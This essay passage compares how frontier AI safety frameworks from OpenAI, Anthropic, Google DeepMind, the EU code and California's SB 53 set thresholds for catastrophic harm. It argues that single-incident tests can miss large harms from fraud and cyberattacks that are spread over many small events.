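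OpenAI had to respond in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, partly because of a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 3 September it released the model with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

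The attacks the NCSC recorded that autumn used known weaknesses, so they did not depend on abilities that OpenAI would class as Critical. A threshold based on scale fits those attacks better than one based on novelty, but OpenAI's thresholds bind only OpenAI.

### The single-incident test

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework did not replace the company's earlier document, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

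The new document adds a much lower threshold for harm. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The dollar figure is at most 1/200 of the one in the Preparedness Framework. However, the older definition leaves room for adding up losses from separate incidents, which the new one does not allow.

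OpenAI sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help with known methods of attack, including coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 repeats the wording about removing bottlenecks to scaling and applies it to the uplift a model gives small organisations. A model can therefore help with many attacks and stay in the lowest tier if it does not remove whatever was limiting their number.

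OpenAI put manipulation back on the list a year after dropping persuasion, because the EU requires companies to consider it. OpenAI has not set proper tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that watching how people use a released model often deals with influence operations better than testing it beforehand.

The single-incident measure comes from SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack or theft that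 the model commits without meaningful human oversight. Theft includes theft by deception, so SB 53 can cover a fraud run by an AI agent, but only if a single incident exceeds one of those thresholds.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks, but it does not forbid companies from releasing a model that poses them. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and they face fines if they break their commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

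### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds and none of them concerns cyberattacks:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- It can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- Organisations rely on it so heavily that sabotage by the model could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe.
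- It can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research in fields that affect international security.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds measure scale in part. The threshold for known weapons concerns how many people could make them, as OpenAI's does. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI's contribution doubles the pace of progress. An equally capable model that did the same work at 100 times the cost would not meet the first condition.

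Anthropic's threshold for new weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. The resulting weapon must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. One of these, published in December 2025, has tiers for cyber offence. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reported that every member company had a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but found that thresholds for these threats could be hard to set and evaluate.

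Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so in principle many small effects could add up to a severe total. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added lower thresholds to notice less extreme risks sooner.

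The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the code, lists the four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two include making attacks easier to carry out as well as more damaging. Manipulation includes influencing large populations, even if the effect on each person is small.

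Under the code, companies define their own tiers. METR suggested, for example, a tier for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks at no more than the cost of human experts. A model would reach it by succeeding half the time on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. People can already solve those problems, so the tier tests whether a model can do so cheaply and repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra must be well past it, given its results on AISI's harder network.

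| Rule | New capability | Cheaper repetition | Size of one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 dialling law | No | Yes, it counts each call | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, mainly at Critical | Yes, mainly at High | No, but the total must be very large |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, mainly at Tier 3 | Yes, at Tier 2 for cyberattacks | Yes, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
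| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Partly, through the number of capable people and the cost of research | No fixed figure |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Partly, through added expected harm from manipulation | No fixed figure |
| EU code | Yes | Partly, through lower barriers and effects on large populations | No fixed figure |
| SB 53 | Only for listed kinds of conduct | No | Yes, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |

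### Harm spread over many small events

Of these rules, only the dialling law adds up small harms without requiring a catastrophe. The newer rules often account for AI's ability to multiply attacks, but they mostly depend on whether the result could be disastrous.

SB 53's $1 billion limit applies to single incidents, so it can leave out a lot of harm from fraud. If AI doubled the $4.9 billion that older Americans reported losing to online fraud in 2024, the extra losses each year would be almost five times the limit. But at the average loss of about $33,000, a single incident would need about 30,000 victims to reach $1 billion. A model could cause all these extra losses by helping thousands of separate fraudsters, without any one incident coming close to the limit.

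The result can also depend on how attackers cause the damage, even when the total is the same. In the ransomware baseline by Murray and colleagues, a successful attack on a small business does about $0.8 million of damage, so 1,250 such attacks would do $1 billion. This would look like a single incident if attackers reached all the victims by breaking into one software supplier, but like 1,250 small ones if they broke into each business separately.

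SB 53's single-incident test can cover the smaller of two expected harms and exclude the larger. Suppose one model creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster costing $2 billion, and another lets fraudsters take $500 a year from each of 200,000 people. The expected loss is $20 million a year from the first model and $100 million from the second, but only the first involves a single event large enough to meet the test.

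A rule that counts deaths and dollars would miss some harms, even if it covered a whole year instead of one incident. Grok's sexualised images did serious damage, but as far as anyone knows, few of the victims died or lost property because of them. The same is true of people who stop speaking freely because they think the state is reading their messages.

### The case for narrow catastrophe rules

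Companies have reasons for leaving small harms out of these frameworks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safeguards cover many lesser harms. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on catastrophic risks and handles other misuse through its terms of use. Societies can also learn to deal with fraud from small cases, but they would face a first biological attack without that experience.

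Rules meant to prevent catastrophes are also expensive to follow, because they can require outside testing, tight security and delayed releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes limiting such duties to very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If the same duties applied to every product that might help someone commit a small fraud, they would cover email programs and photo editors.

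Diffuse harm is also harder to test for before a release. Researchers can check whether a model finds software flaws, but the total lost to fraud depends on how many criminals use the model, whom they target and how banks respond. A rule limiting a model's total contribution to fraud would therefore be very hard to enforce.

Other laws already deal with many of these harms one at a time. Fraud and extortion are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, the Take It Down Act covers some sexual images, and the rulings in *Jones* and *Carpenter* limit some cheap surveillance by US police. On this view, a catastrophe rule doesn't need to cover a $500 fraud, because the fraud is already illegal.

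That answer is convincing about the rules' aims but less so about their results. A prosecutor still has to find each offender and prove each case, and AI does not reduce that work as much as it reduces the work of committing fraud. The dialling law set a penalty for each call but still could not reach callers abroad. Rules for intermediary companies can help, as when Congress made phone companies check callers' numbers. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent similarly puts a duty on the provider without requiring a mass incident first. Neither rule requires anyone to estimate a model's share of the total harm.

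The defence also depends on other laws staying in force. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the US Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal system for catastrophic risks, and then only on specific matters such as testing models for those risks. Under this proposal, other state laws and ordinary claims for damages would survive, and courts would resolve any doubt in the states' favour. If Congress instead passed narrow catastrophe rules and used them to override the states' broader AI laws, the protections that were supposed to justify leaving out harm from small events could stop covering much of it.
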